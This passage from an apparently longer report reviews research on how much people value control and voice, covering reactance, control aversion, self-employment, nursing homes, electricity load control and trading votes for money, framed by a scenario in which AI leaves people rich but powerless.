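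Even a hearing that changed nothing may have given the woman something she wanted, because people may value being heard for its own sake. But this justifies such a hearing only if they know it changes nothing. The judge's performance worked partly because it looked like a trial. MacCoun suggests testing for deception by comparing the effect people believe a procedure has on the outcome with its real effect. This avoids deciding for them what they ought to want.

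People's standards for a procedure also seem to change once they know the result. Tyler, Huo and Lind (1999) found that people at first prefer procedures that seem likely to get them the best outcome, but afterwards judge a procedure by how well it treated them. Tyler and his colleagues think the later view is more accurate, because people overestimate how selfish they are until they go through the process. MacCoun suspects that people may instead be making peace with a result they can no longer change.

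In either case, people choosing in advance whether to live in the rich-but-powerless scenario would probably care whether they could influence decisions. People already living in it might care more whether officials, human or artificial, listened politely. A survey taken beforehand could therefore overstate how unhappy they would be with the procedures, and one taken afterwards could fail to measure what they had lost.

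### What procedures can replace

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) note that people judge an institution more by whether its procedures are fair, but their satisfaction with the results depends more on whether the outcomes are fair. Across 45 studies, they also found that procedures typically matter more when outcomes are bad. If this carries over, people made rich by AI would care less about procedures than the poor do now, at least in decisions about money. They might still care a great deal when other decisions went against them, such as those about their town or what their children learned.

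Good treatment also helps less when people have strong moral convictions about the result. Skitka and Houston (2001) found that fair procedures improved people's opinion of a verdict when the defendant's guilt was unclear. When people had independent evidence that he was innocent, they thought a conviction was unfair no matter how good the trial had been. Hearings would probably do little to calm people who believed an AI government was doing something deeply wrong.

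A hearing also does not give people the bargaining power that responders in the ultimatum game get from their veto. A player in the dictator game who listened to the recipient first might give more, but would not have to.

Even the litigants in New Jersey could reject the arbitrator's award and go to trial, and their satisfaction with the hearing may have depended partly on having that option. The workers who had lost their jobs could still sue. The students who commented on a final decision could not reject it, but they had to put up with it only for the length of an experiment.

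## Experiments on how people react when freedom is taken away

Psychologists have evidence that people who lose a freedom sometimes fight to get it back and sometimes decide that they never cared much about it. In the rich-but-powerless scenario, people could therefore fight back and end the arrangement, or they might come to defend it, even if most would have refused it beforehand.

### What Brehm predicted

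The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. He defined a freedom as anything a person believes she can do, now or later, whether or not the law allows it. According to The Decision Lab's *Reactance Theory*, a threat to a freedom provokes a person only if she believes she has that freedom, and her reaction is stronger the more the freedom matters to her. The threat can be a law, an order, or a friend who pushes too hard. One restriction can also lead people to expect others, so a ban on skiing might annoy someone who never skis if she thinks hiking will be banned next.

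The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing. When that is too difficult or risky, the theory predicts that people will want it more, do something similar, or turn against whoever restricted them. Someone who feels bullied by a health leaflet may criticize the advice or its author, two reactions that *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* describes. Brehm thought researchers could only infer reactance from such effects, but many now measure it by asking people how angry they are and what critical thoughts they had. He also thought a person might give up a minor freedom with little resistance to protect one she values more.

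In a 1966 experiment, Brehm and three colleagues asked students to rate some records and promised them one as a gift. Students who expected to choose their record, and then learned that one was unavailable, rated the missing record much more desirable than before. Students who had never expected a choice did not react this way. Without that comparison, scarcity alone might have explained the higher ratings.

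Most recent experiments use messages instead of gifts, giving some participants forceful advice ("you must stop") and others gentler advice ("you could consider stopping"). *Message effects on psychological reactance* pooled 33 such studies from 2005 to 2024. Forceful language had a correlation of 0.20 with reactance, 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with critical thoughts. These effects are real but small. A randomly chosen reader of a forceful message would show more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of a gentle one about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

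*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled health studies with 10,658 participants, partly because earlier work disagreed about how reactance affects persuasion. PsyPost reported that, in a meta-analysis of the same kind of message, adding more threatening features did not make the reaction stronger. Neither analysis is much evidence about losing power, because people who read a threatening health message can still smoke, drink or ignore the advice.

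### Giving less to someone who insists on a minimum

Economists have studied restrictions that do bind. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired a principal with an agent who starts with 120 points. The agent chooses how many points, x, to transfer to the principal, and the experimenters double the transfer, so the agent ends up with 120 − x and the principal with 2x. An agent who cares only about money transfers nothing. An agent who wants equal payoffs transfers 40, which leaves each player with 80.

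Before the agent decides, the principal can require him to transfer a small minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions. The agent says in advance how much he would transfer with the minimum and without it. If he cares only about money, the minimum can only help the principal. If he already planned to transfer 30, a minimum of 10 doesn't prevent him from doing so, and it should not matter to him.

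But the minimum did matter to many agents. With a minimum of 5 points, the average transfer fell from about 25 to 12, and with a minimum of 10 it fell from 23 to about 18. With a minimum of 20 it rose from about 17 to 25, because the extra points forced from selfish agents outweighed what the others held back out of resentment.

Even mild resentment can make a low minimum unprofitable. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of agents would freely transfer nothing and the rest would transfer 30 points. A minimum of 10 gains the principal an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points per agent from the selfish ones. This gain disappears if the others cut their transfers by 3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 4.3 points, about a seventh.

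The agents may not have been reacting to a loss of freedom, since they lost only the option of transferring less than 10. Falk and Kosfeld attributed the drop to agents feeling that the principal did not trust them. This explains why agents transferred considerably more when the experimenters set the same minimum, which restricted them equally but was not a sign of the principal's distrust.

In *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension*, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants in all. They largely confirmed that some agents give less when the principal controls them. Unlike Falk and Kosfeld, however, they usually found this effect too small to cancel out what the principal gained by controlling the selfish agents.

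Other experimenters have found conditions that shrink the hidden cost. Agents minded less when the minimum protected money that already belonged to the principal, or when she had not singled out one agent. In another experiment, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. People seem to object less to a rule that has a good reason or applies to everybody.

### The same behaviour, recommended or enforced

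Schmelz later took the question from the laboratory to public policy. Schmelz and Bowles (2026), in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,306 Germans in April 2022. For example, they asked each person how far they agreed with not driving in city centres if the government strongly recommended it, and if the government banned driving there and checked. People answered both questions on a scale from 0 ("not agree at all") to 4 ("fully agree"). Schmelz and Bowles call it control aversion when someone agrees less with the enforced version.

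They asked about five climate measures and five Covid measures, and found control aversion for all ten. When a 21 °C limit on living-room temperature was voluntary, 63 per cent chose one of the two highest levels of agreement and 11 per cent chose the lowest. When the government enforced it, 25 per cent chose one of the two highest levels and 43 per cent chose the lowest. On average across the measures in each group, enforcement reduced agreement by 52 per cent more for climate than for Covid.

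These questions concern how people feel about doing what a rule requires, not whether they would vote for the rule or obey it. A person could dislike turning down her heating under orders and still comply. Schmelz and Bowles think such people might end up angry at the government and at those who called for the policy. They warn that this anger can spread, and they think hostility to mask and vaccine mandates spread to health workers and to science in general.

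The belief that a rule "restricts my freedom" best predicted control aversion to the climate measures, which fits Brehm's theory. But for each of the ten measures, only a minority held this belief, from 25 per cent for short-haul flights to 48 per cent for meat. People who thought a measure worked were usually less control-averse, and those most convinced that masks and travel limits worked preferred them enforced. For limits on meat and room temperature, however, neither belief in the measure nor trust in institutions seemed to reduce control aversion. Schmelz and Bowles suspect that people treat intrusions on the body and the home differently from other rules. Presenting the climate measures as a shared moral duty, or as a way to stop others from shirking, made little difference.

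All these links are correlations, as Schmelz and Bowles point out. For example, a keen driver's dislike of car bans may lead him to believe that they don't work.

Part of the gap Schmelz and Bowles measured between the two answers probably also reflects the instrumental value of control. A recommendation lets people make exceptions, so someone can agree with it and still plan to turn up the heating when her elderly father visits. An enforced rule removes that option, and she may miss it because it was useful.

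An important strength of their method is that people's stated agreement with voluntary Covid measures in earlier waves of the survey accurately predicted how many would later get vaccinated or install a tracing app. Control aversion to Covid rules also stayed about the same over four waves and two years, even though the rules, the information and the danger changed, so people did not simply get used to enforcement in that time.

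Schmelz and Bowles don't conclude that governments should avoid mandates. They describe how a temporary ban could change behaviour for good, using electric cars. These become cheaper to run as more people buy them, because charging points spread and factories produce more. A person buys one if

cost of electric car − value she puts on driving green < cost of petrol car

Suppose a petrol car costs $400 a month and an electric one costs $450 while electric cars are rare. A driver who values driving green at $40 a month keeps her petrol car, since 450 − 40 = 410, which is more than 400. The city then bans petrol cars, so she has to spend $30 a month on taxis, which raises the cost of keeping her petrol car to $430. She switches if resentment of the ban lowers the value she puts on driving green to $25, since 450 − 25 = 425, but not if it lowers it to $10, since 450 − 10 = 440. Once enough other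 people have switched that an electric car costs only $380, she would buy one even without a ban and even if she put no value on driving green.

Bowles told Mother Jones (2026) that mandates can sometimes carry a society past such a tipping point, but that "they come with costs". In this model, the government needs to enforce the restriction only until people have rearranged their lives around it, even if they never come to like it.

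### Talking oneself into a restriction

Other psychologists have long reported the opposite of reactance in experiments where people find merits in decisions they have already made and in social systems they cannot leave. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise a restriction if it is sure to happen but resist it if they might still avoid it.

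In their first study, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. Another group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The remaining students read that it would take effect only if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the control group, students who thought the law was certain liked the lower limits more, and those who thought it merely likely liked them less. Only frequent drivers showed either reaction, as one would expect if people react only to losing freedoms they use.

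The students may simply have inferred from the wording that a law sure to pass was sensible and one that still needed a vote was controversial. In a second study, Laurin and colleagues therefore told 258 American adults about a ban on using a phone while driving. The ban was in either the United States or India. The wording carried the same hints in both versions, but only the American ban would affect the participants.

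People who read that the American ban was certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than people who read the same about India did. People who read that the American ban was uncertain said it mattered more. It made no difference whether officials had a "reasonable" or a "quite small" chance of rejecting the ban. If this is right, people keep wanting a freedom until there is no real chance of saving it, rather than gradually losing interest as its loss becomes more likely. Laurin explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* that fighting a hopeless battle is pointless, but wanting the thing more helps people fight a battle they might win.

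The evidence for this idea is thin. Each group had about 25 people in the first study and about 32 in the second, so the studies could reliably detect only large effects. In the first, the fall in support among those who read about the uncertain law was borderline, since chance alone would produce a fall that large about 6 times in 100. Participants rated a hypothetical law minutes after reading about it, and nobody lost anything. People may also find it harder to admit that they like phoning while driving once it is about to become a crime. No direct replication of either study appears to have been published.

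Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found in *Response to restrictive policies* that attention also matters. People reacted against restrictive policies when they noticed the restriction and could think it through. They viewed the policies favourably when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they were too mentally occupied to think about it. People may therefore put up little resistance to a restriction they hardly notice, even if they could still stop it.

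Support from older research on rationalisation has also weakened. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who freely argue for something they oppose feel uncomfortable and shift their opinion to fit what they said, while those who had no choice can blame whoever made them do it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Students who chose to write an essay against their own view did not change their minds more than those told to write it.

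This undermines the standard account of why people rationalise, but it does not contradict Laurin and colleagues, whose participants had no choice about the ban. In the replication, compared with people who wrote about something neutral, people who wrote against their own view moved towards the position they had argued for, whether or not they had a choice. They may have been justifying what they had done, or their own arguments may have persuaded them.

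### Leaning on a stronger power

Aaron Kay, who co-wrote both studies of restrictive policies, also helped develop compensatory control theory. According to the theory, people need to believe the world is orderly, so when they feel they have little control over their own lives, they put more faith in something outside themselves that seems to be in charge, such as God or the state. If the theory is right, losing power could make people more attached to whoever has it.

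In *God and the Government* (2008), Kay and colleagues tried to make people feel powerless by asking them to recall an event they could not control. These people then defended their political system more strongly than others did. They also believed more firmly in God, but only when the researchers described God as being in control rather than as a creator. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* singles out this detail as support for the theory. In surveys from dozens of countries, people who felt less control over their lives wanted the government to take more responsibility. A simpler explanation for this last result is that poor people tend to feel less control and also need more government help.

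Later attempts to reproduce the experimental effects have often failed. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the God experiment in the United States and the Netherlands, following a plan they had published beforehand. Recalling a loss of control did not increase belief in a controlling God in either country. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* reports that, in the same study, Americans who felt less control over their lives in general believed more in such a God. The study found no such link among the Dutch.

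*What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* lists other failures. In seven experiments, van Elk and Lodder found no effect on magical thinking, paranormal beliefs or belief in conspiracies. Most of these attempts changed either the method or the belief being tested, so they do not show that the original results were false. A meta-analysis summarised in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* found that experimental threats to control slightly increased belief in specific conspiracies but not belief in conspiracies generally. Some experiments do support the theory. In *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition*, for example, people who felt less in control believed more in the ability to foresee the future.

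The results may be mixed partly because remembering a bad day is a weak substitute for being powerless. It may lower a person's mood without changing how much control she thinks she has. The failures therefore count more against the experiments than against the idea that years of powerlessness make people cling to authority. Evidence about lasting conditions would test that idea better, but for now the idea rests mostly on correlations that differ between countries.

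### When people resist and when they accept

Of the factors that might turn resistance into acceptance, certainty has the most direct experimental support, but Chile's nationwide ban on plastic bags in 2019 shows that it is not enough. *How do I carry all this now* finds that many shoppers strongly resented the ban and refused to accept it even though it was already law. The paper attributes this to the disruption of a whole routine, since bags were part of how people shopped and carried things home. Ireland had virtually eliminated plastic bags with a small tax in 2002, which Schmelz and Bowles cite as a success. Irish shoppers who forgot their own bags could still buy one, which may help explain the different reactions, but the two countries also differed in many other ways.

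Laurin and colleagues would count a restriction as absolute only if it were also permanent and complete. They never varied permanence and completeness separately, so their results show how people react to a law that is sure to start, not to one that can never be repealed. They suggest that the 2011 uprisings in the Middle East fit their theory, since citizens who had put up with their rulers for decades turned on them after seeing similar regimes fall. That is a guess, but it implies that acceptance could collapse quickly if people came to believe that an arrangement was reversible. Rulers who want acceptance would therefore have a reason to make their rule look permanent.

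How suddenly a restriction arrives probably matters too, though none of these experiments varied it. Laurin and colleagues say that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, even if nothing can stop the restrictions. Their example is a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from today. Research on attention suggests that small steps would provoke less resistance than one large step, because people may not notice each one.

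In the laboratory, people's reactions to a restriction clearly depend on who imposes it. Agents gave more when the experimenters set a minimum than when the principal set the same minimum. In voting experiments by Dal Bó and colleagues, a fine worked better when the group had chosen it. Outside the laboratory, people who trusted public institutions more showed less control aversion to some climate measures, but the link was modest.

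According to Brehm's theory, people feel robbed of a freedom only if they believe they had it. The experiment with the records supports this, and so does the first wave of the German Covid survey, which 4,799 people answered near the end of the first lockdown in 2020. Respondents who had grown up under East Germany's coercive regime were less often control-averse than other Germans. They also differed in income, politics and other ways, so their upbringing may not be the cause. If it is, people born after a freedom is lost should resist less than those who remember having it.

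## Field evidence from jobs, care homes and household energy

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two, with a few dollars at stake. Outside the laboratory, people make choices about control that affect their income for decades, and some live with little control for years. Field studies let researchers see what people do when a lot depends on control.

Field researchers can rarely separate how much people value control for its own sake from how much they value it for what it gets them. Someone who starts a business gains control, but her hours, taxes, risks and prospects also change, so the income she gives up doesn't measure how much she values control alone.

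### Earning less to be one's own boss

Hamilton (2000), in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, found that most business owners start and stay in business although they earn less at first than they would as employees and their earnings grow more slowly. Among people who had been in business for ten years, the median gap was 35 per cent. The gap did not arise because less able employees were more likely to become entrepreneurs. Hamilton concluded that self-employment has large benefits other than money.

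Surveys of job satisfaction suggest that independence is one of those benefits. In *Being Independent is a Great Thing*, Benz and Frey (2008) found that self-employed people are more satisfied with their work than employees with the same income and hours. In *The Value of Autonomy*, they found the same pattern in 23 countries and attributed it to the greater autonomy of the self-employed.

However, different kinds of people choose self-employment and employment. Lange (2012), in *Job satisfaction and self-employment*, notes that economists usually credit autonomy for the difference in satisfaction, while psychologists think that values and personality also matter. Fuchs-Schündeln (2009), in *On preferences for being self-employed*, used German reunification to identify who was likely to value independence, without relying on the occupations people had chosen. She too found that the self-employed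 were more satisfied at a given income. Even so, reports from people who chose independence may not tell us how much everyone else would miss it.

### Other explanations for the earnings gap

Self-employed people may earn some of the missing income but not report it in surveys. *Wealth, Tastes, and Entrepreneurial Choice* cites a 2014 estimate by Hurst, Li and Pugsley that the self-employed under-report their income to household surveys by about 25 per cent. If an employee and a shopkeeper both earn $60,000, but the shopkeeper reports $45,000, researchers will see a $15,000 gap that doesn't exist. Hamilton still found a gap after allowing for under-reporting, though its size depends on how much income owners hide.

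Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2023), in *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, used American tax records instead of surveys. They compared people who were mostly self-employed between 2000 and 2015 with people who were mostly employees. At age 25, the self-employed earned $42,500 on average and the employees $34,600. At 55, the averages were $202,100 and $96,000. People who became self-employed also earned more after the switch than similar people who stayed in their jobs. Bhandari and colleagues take this to suggest that money drives entrepreneurs.

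These are averages, whereas Hamilton's 35 per cent is a median. Owners can earn more than employees on average even if the typical owner earns less. If four owners each earn $50,000 and a fifth earns $400,000, their average is $120,000, but an employee on $70,000 earns more than four of the five. Bhandari and colleagues say they study the typical dollar earned in self-employment, not the typical entrepreneur. So both results can be right, and the typical owner may still give up income.

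Optimism could also lead people into businesses that pay badly. In a 1988 survey by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 81 per cent of nearly 3,000 American entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 7 in 10 or better, and a third were certain they would succeed. Someone who expects to get rich is not knowingly giving up income for independence. Optimism explains why people start a business better than why they stay, since an owner of ten years has seen what the business earns.

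People can also try a business and go back to a job if it fails. Suppose a job pays $50,000 a year, and a business has a one-in-three chance of paying $80,000 and otherwise pays $30,000. The business pays $46,667 a year on average, less than the job. But someone with ten working years left can try it for a year and go back to the job if it fails. If it succeeds, she earns $800,000 over the ten years. If it fails, she earns $30,000 in the first year and $50,000 in each of the other nine, or $480,000 in total. Her average is about $587,000, compared with $500,000 if she never tries.

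Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, estimated the value of being able to return to paid work. Including it reverses the usual result for the median male worker, who should then expect to earn more over his life by trying self-employment. This weakens the case that people give up income to be independent when they start a business. It does less to explain the behavior of Hamilton's owners, who had stayed in business for ten years and could have returned to paid work long before.

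The 35 per cent is therefore probably too high an estimate of the income the typical owner gives up. But owners also take on more risk and often work longer hours, so they may be giving up more than income. Nobody can work out the value of independence from the earnings gap without knowing how much owners mind the risk and the hours.

### What workers will pay to control their hours

Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais measured the value of one part of autonomy at work more directly in an experiment published in 2017. Applicants for jobs at an American call centre chose between positions with different wages and working arrangements. Most would not accept lower pay for flexible hours. But the average applicant would give up 20 per cent of her wages to avoid a schedule that the employer set at short notice, and 8 per cent to work from home.

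This resembles the card game in Cologne, where many students paid to stop someone else from deciding for them but few seemed to value choice itself. The resemblance is loose because an unpredictable schedule also disrupts childcare, sleep and second jobs. A worker might pay 20 per cent to avoid it even if she did not mind being told what to do, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 20 per cent reflects a desire for control itself.

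### Small choices in a nursing home

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that nursing-home residents were in poor condition partly because they made almost no decisions, and that some of the damage was reversible. For *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they chose two floors with similar residents in a Connecticut home and randomly assigned a treatment to each. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could choose and look after a plant, and decide when to go to a film night. Residents on the other floor were told that the staff were responsible for them and would take care of such things.

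Residents with more choices became happier, more alert and more active. This looks like evidence that people value control for its own sake, because the choices made almost no difference to residents' material circumstances. But residents also heard in the speech that the home considered them capable, and the staff may have treated them differently afterwards.

The experiment was also small. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* lists 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51 per cent. Langer and Rodin assigned floors rather than individuals, so they had only one treated group and one comparison group, and a kinder nurse on one floor could have produced the same difference.

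Their follow-up eighteen months later is more famous, and the consultancy SUE Behavioural Design calls its mortality figure one of the most cited results in the field. Of the 47 residents who had more control, 7 had died (15 per cent), against 13 of the 44 others (30 per cent). Rodin and Langer first reported the difference as clearly significant, but they had made a mistake in the statistical test, and the journal's 1978 correction made it only borderline. Even if we ignore the problem with the floors, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9 times in 100.

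Later trials were inconclusive. Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Some residents chose when the visits took place and how long they lasted, while others only knew the times in advance. Both groups did better than residents who had random visits or none, but choosing the visits helped no more than knowing when they would happen. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up after the visits had ended and found that the two groups that had benefited had declined sharply, while the others had not. Taking away a benefit may therefore do more harm than never providing it, though the benefit here seems to have come more from predictable company than from control.

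A trial in *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* was more like Langer and Rodin's, with a speech about responsibility and real opportunities to choose. With 14 residents in each group, it could reliably detect only very large effects. Care homes are the closest thing in this literature to a life with good material care and few decisions, but these experiments are too weak to show how much harm that life does or whether lack of control causes it.

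### Job control and heart disease

The Whitehall studies of British civil servants followed far more people, starting with about 18,000 men in 1967. Those in the lowest grades died of heart disease several times as often as those at the top, although almost all had secure office jobs and none were destitute. The second study, Whitehall II, recruited 10,308 men and women in London between 1985 and 1988 and included questions about how much say they had over their work.

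Hans Bosma, Michael Marmot and colleagues reported in 1997 that people who had little control over their work in two successive surveys had nearly twice the odds of developing heart disease as people who had a lot of control in both. They also found a link when personnel managers rated how much control each job allowed, so the result does not simply reflect unhappy people complaining more about their work.

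But jobs with little control are usually low-grade jobs, which also bring lower pay and status. The people in these jobs may also have been less healthy to start with. Using the same data, the economists Anne Case and Christina Paxson argued in 2011 that health and circumstances in childhood affect both the grade people reach and their health as adults. If so, some of the link would remain even if every clerk got more say over his work.

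Later estimates are also smaller. In 2012, Mika Kivimäki and colleagues pooled data on about 197,000 people from 13 European studies and found that those whose jobs combined high demands with little control had a 23 per cent higher risk of heart disease than others. Because this measure includes demands, it does not isolate the effect of control. It also covers only control over daily work, and civil servants with plenty of discretion over their own files still had no vote on who ran the service.

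### Letting the electricity company switch things off

Some electricity companies pay customers for permission to switch off their air conditioners, water heaters or car chargers when power is scarce. These direct load control contracts come close to paying people to let a machine decide. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) cites a survey of 32 American programmes in which participation ranged from 0.3 to 30.4 per cent and averaged 9.4 per cent. People may stay out because they dislike giving up control, but also because they distrust the company, never read the offer or expect to be too hot.

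Korting explains how to separate control from comfort. Suppose a household would pay up to $3 for an hour of air conditioning. On nine days out of ten it pays 75 cents, but on the tenth, power is scarce. Under one contract the company turns the air conditioner off, and under the other it raises the price to $3.35, so the household turns it off itself. The household gets the same cooling for the same money either way, so if it will pay more for the second contract, it is paying to make the decision itself.

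She tested this with 180 students at Cornell, who solved word searches for $1 a word. They found 3.6 words on average in 30 seconds and 7.3 in 60 seconds, and would pay $2.66 on average for the extra time. Korting then offered them a gamble. With an 80 per cent chance they could buy the extra time for $1.25, and with a 20 per cent chance they could not buy it at all. She asked for the highest fixed price at which they would rather have the extra time on sale for certain. Losing the chance to buy is as bad as having to pay the full $2.66, so a student who cares only about average earnings should say

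0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 2.66 ≈ $1.53

People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, and allowing for this raises the figure to about $1.61. The students' answers averaged 29 cents more than the price Korting predicted, a premium of 17.2 per cent. The premium was 32 per cent when she doubled the chance of losing the option. About three quarters of the students had a positive premium. The students also overpaid by 8 per cent to avoid a version that only raised the price and took no choice away. Korting subtracts this to get her lowest estimate, 9 per cent.

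These percentages understate how much of a real payment might reflect the intrinsic value of control, because they include the $1.25 that students would have paid for the time anyway. By a rough calculation from her averages, students would pay about 65 cents more to avoid the risk of losing the option. Of this, 28 cents covers their average loss, 8 cents comes from overweighting the small risk, and the other 29 cents, a little under half, is the control premium. On her lowest estimate, the premium's share would be about a quarter.

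Even that part may not be purely intrinsic. Korting suspects that students overrated the usefulness of having an option, and some wanted to keep it at a price they said they would never pay. Overestimating how often one will use an option is a mistake about its instrumental value. She also left out 137 people who answered carelessly or inconsistently. But a random draw took the choice away in her experiment, whereas real customers might be more reluctant to give control to a company they distrust.

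Southern California Edison's programme shows what a company will pay for control of its customers' air conditioning. According to Korting's summary, customers got a $160 bill credit if the company could switch their units off completely during an event, but $80 if they kept the right to override it five times a year. They therefore earned an average of $16 for each override they gave up. Most of an override's value is probably instrumental, since a customer can save her overrides for the hottest days.

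In *What Will You Accept?* (Liepold and Madlener, 2025), 10,346 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland chose between hypothetical energy contracts. Payment mattered most, but people strongly preferred contracts that let them keep some control, and would accept less money in return. In *Impact of monetary incentives on the adoption of direct load control* (Cerruti, Filippini and colleagues, 2023), both a video and a payment persuaded customers to sign up for a real contract, and the payment seemed more persuasive.

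Many people will hand over some control when it is convenient. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Load Off*, offered Canadian households a few dollars for using less electricity during occasional three-hour periods. Of those invited to let the utility adjust their heaters and car chargers automatically, 42 per cent joined, compared with 48 per cent of those offered the same equipment under their own control, a difference that could be due to chance. During these periods, the first group cut its electricity use by 26 per cent and the second by only 5 per cent. Households in the first group could override the utility by pressing a button, but they did so only 4 per cent of the time.

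These households had already downloaded the utility's app, so they were probably more willing than most to accept automation. Automation also earned them money without any effort, which could have outweighed a real dislike of giving up control. The trial shows that convenience often overcomes such a dislike when little is at stake. *Shifting Household Power Demand across Time* (Khanna, Martin and Muûls, 2024) also found large reductions in demand from paid automatic switch-offs in more than 1,000 urban Indian homes, but the switch-offs lasted only half an hour. The energy research programme Users TCP (2026) now recommends both automating such changes and strengthening customers' sense of control.

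### Comparing the field with the laboratory

Field and laboratory results mostly agree. Many people give up money to keep control, at work and at home as well as in experiments, while others readily hand control over. The care-home and health studies instead measure how a lack of control affects people, not what they will pay to avoid it.

The sizes are much harder to compare, partly because the percentages refer to different things. Hamilton's 35 per cent is a share of a person's whole earnings, while the 5 per cent that Freundt and colleagues found is a share of the value of a small gamble. On a $60,000 income, giving up 5 per cent would mean losing $3,000 a year, and giving up 35 per cent would mean losing $21,000. Running a business involves far more control than picking a gamble, so a larger premium makes sense, but part of the difference must come from other ways in which a business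 differs from a job.

The two kinds of evidence match best in the energy contracts, which also show the importance of a way out. In the Canadian trial, people rarely used the override but could use it whenever they wanted. The largest programme in Korting's summary, run by Xcel Energy, allows no overrides and pays customers a $40 credit. Even those customers gave up control only of their air conditioning, and only by signing up.

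## Votes and democracy against money

Customers who let an electricity company switch off their air conditioning give up one kind of decision about their own homes, while people who are rich but powerless would lose their say in decisions that bind everybody. Researchers have tried to measure how much money that say is worth to people. Some have offered voters real money for their votes, and others have asked people to choose between imaginary societies that differ in income and in whether they hold free elections.

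### Selling one's own vote

A single vote almost never decides a national election, so someone who cares only about the result should be willing to sell their vote for very little. In *Do People Care about Democracy?*, Güth and Weck-Hannemann (1997) gave participants the chance to sell their right to vote in the German federal election of 16 October 1994, using a mechanism that gave sellers a reason to state their true price.

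Experiments that measure the price at which people would sell their votes usually work like the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure, with each voter naming the lowest sum she would accept. If she would refuse every sum the experimenters can afford, they learn only that her price is above their highest offer, not whether she would sell for a little more or refuse any amount.

Tontrup and Morton, in *The Value of the Right to Vote*, also offered people real money during a real election. Significantly more people refused to sell their voting rights than went on to vote, so some turned down money to keep a right they did not use. They may have meant to vote and changed their minds. But people also took money more readily for staying away from the polls than for giving up the right to vote. The seller doesn't vote in that election under either deal, so the effect on the result is the same.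 Unless sellers hoped to take the money and vote anyway, the difference reflects the value people place on having the right.

In a second experiment, Tontrup and Morton paid people to vote. Participants who voted only because they were paid still learned more about the parties' positions before the election, which suggests that they took voting seriously once they were going to do it.

People can seem much more willing to sell their vote when the sale is hypothetical. In 2007 a journalism class at New York University surveyed more than 3,000 undergraduates. Of these, 66 per cent said they would give up their vote in the next presidential election for a year's tuition, 20 per cent said they would do it for an iPod, and half said they would give up voting for ever for $1 million. Many of them might still refuse a smaller sum of real money, since a year's tuition was worth tens of thousands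 of dollars. The students also lost nothing by sounding cynical. In Cameron's ultimatum experiment, by contrast, people were more likely to refuse an unfair offer when the money was imaginary. Hypothetical answers can therefore overstate or understate how much people care, perhaps depending on which answer they enjoy giving.

In the AI scenario everyone loses the vote at once, and even a perfect measure of what one vote is worth would not tell us how much that loss matters to people. Someone might sell her own vote cheaply and yet be horrified if the government abolished elections.

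### Trading free elections for income

To estimate how much money elections as a whole are worth to people, researchers use a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed 2,000 people online in each of Brazil, France and the United States in the autumn and winter of 2021–22. Each person saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair, and rated both from 0 to 10.

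The societies differed in six ways:

- the respondent's own income
- the average income
- whether people chose the national government through free elections
- whether there was a public health system
- whether effort or personal connections mattered more for getting ahead
- how unequal incomes were

Because the researchers varied each feature independently, a society without elections was as likely as any other to be rich or to have public health care. They can therefore compare societies with and without elections and attribute the average difference in ratings to the elections. They do the same for income, and divide one effect by the other:

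income rise needed (%) = 100 × effect of free elections ÷ effect of adding one average income

In the American ratings, free elections accounted for 51.6 per cent of the combined effect of all six features, and an extra income equal to the national average accounted for 23.5 per cent. The ratio is about 2.2, so an American would need extra income of about 2.2 times the national average to find a society without elections as attractive as one with them.

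The table gives the rise for each country. The ranges, calculated from the published standard errors, show how far off the estimates could be by chance alone. Dollar amounts are monthly and adjusted for local prices.

| Country | Rise needed to give up free elections | Likely range | Extra income a month | Rise needed to give up public health care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 168% | 113 to 224% | $2,141 | 65% |
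| France | 236% | 126 to 347% | $9,714 | 200% |
| United States | 219% | 142 to 297% | $13,165 | 54% |

Adserà and colleagues conclude that a person's income would have to roughly triple to make up for living without democracy. They showed participants incomes of only 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, and assumed that much larger differences would have proportionally larger effects. If each doubling of income instead added the same amount to a society's rating, an American on the average income would need about nine times as much.

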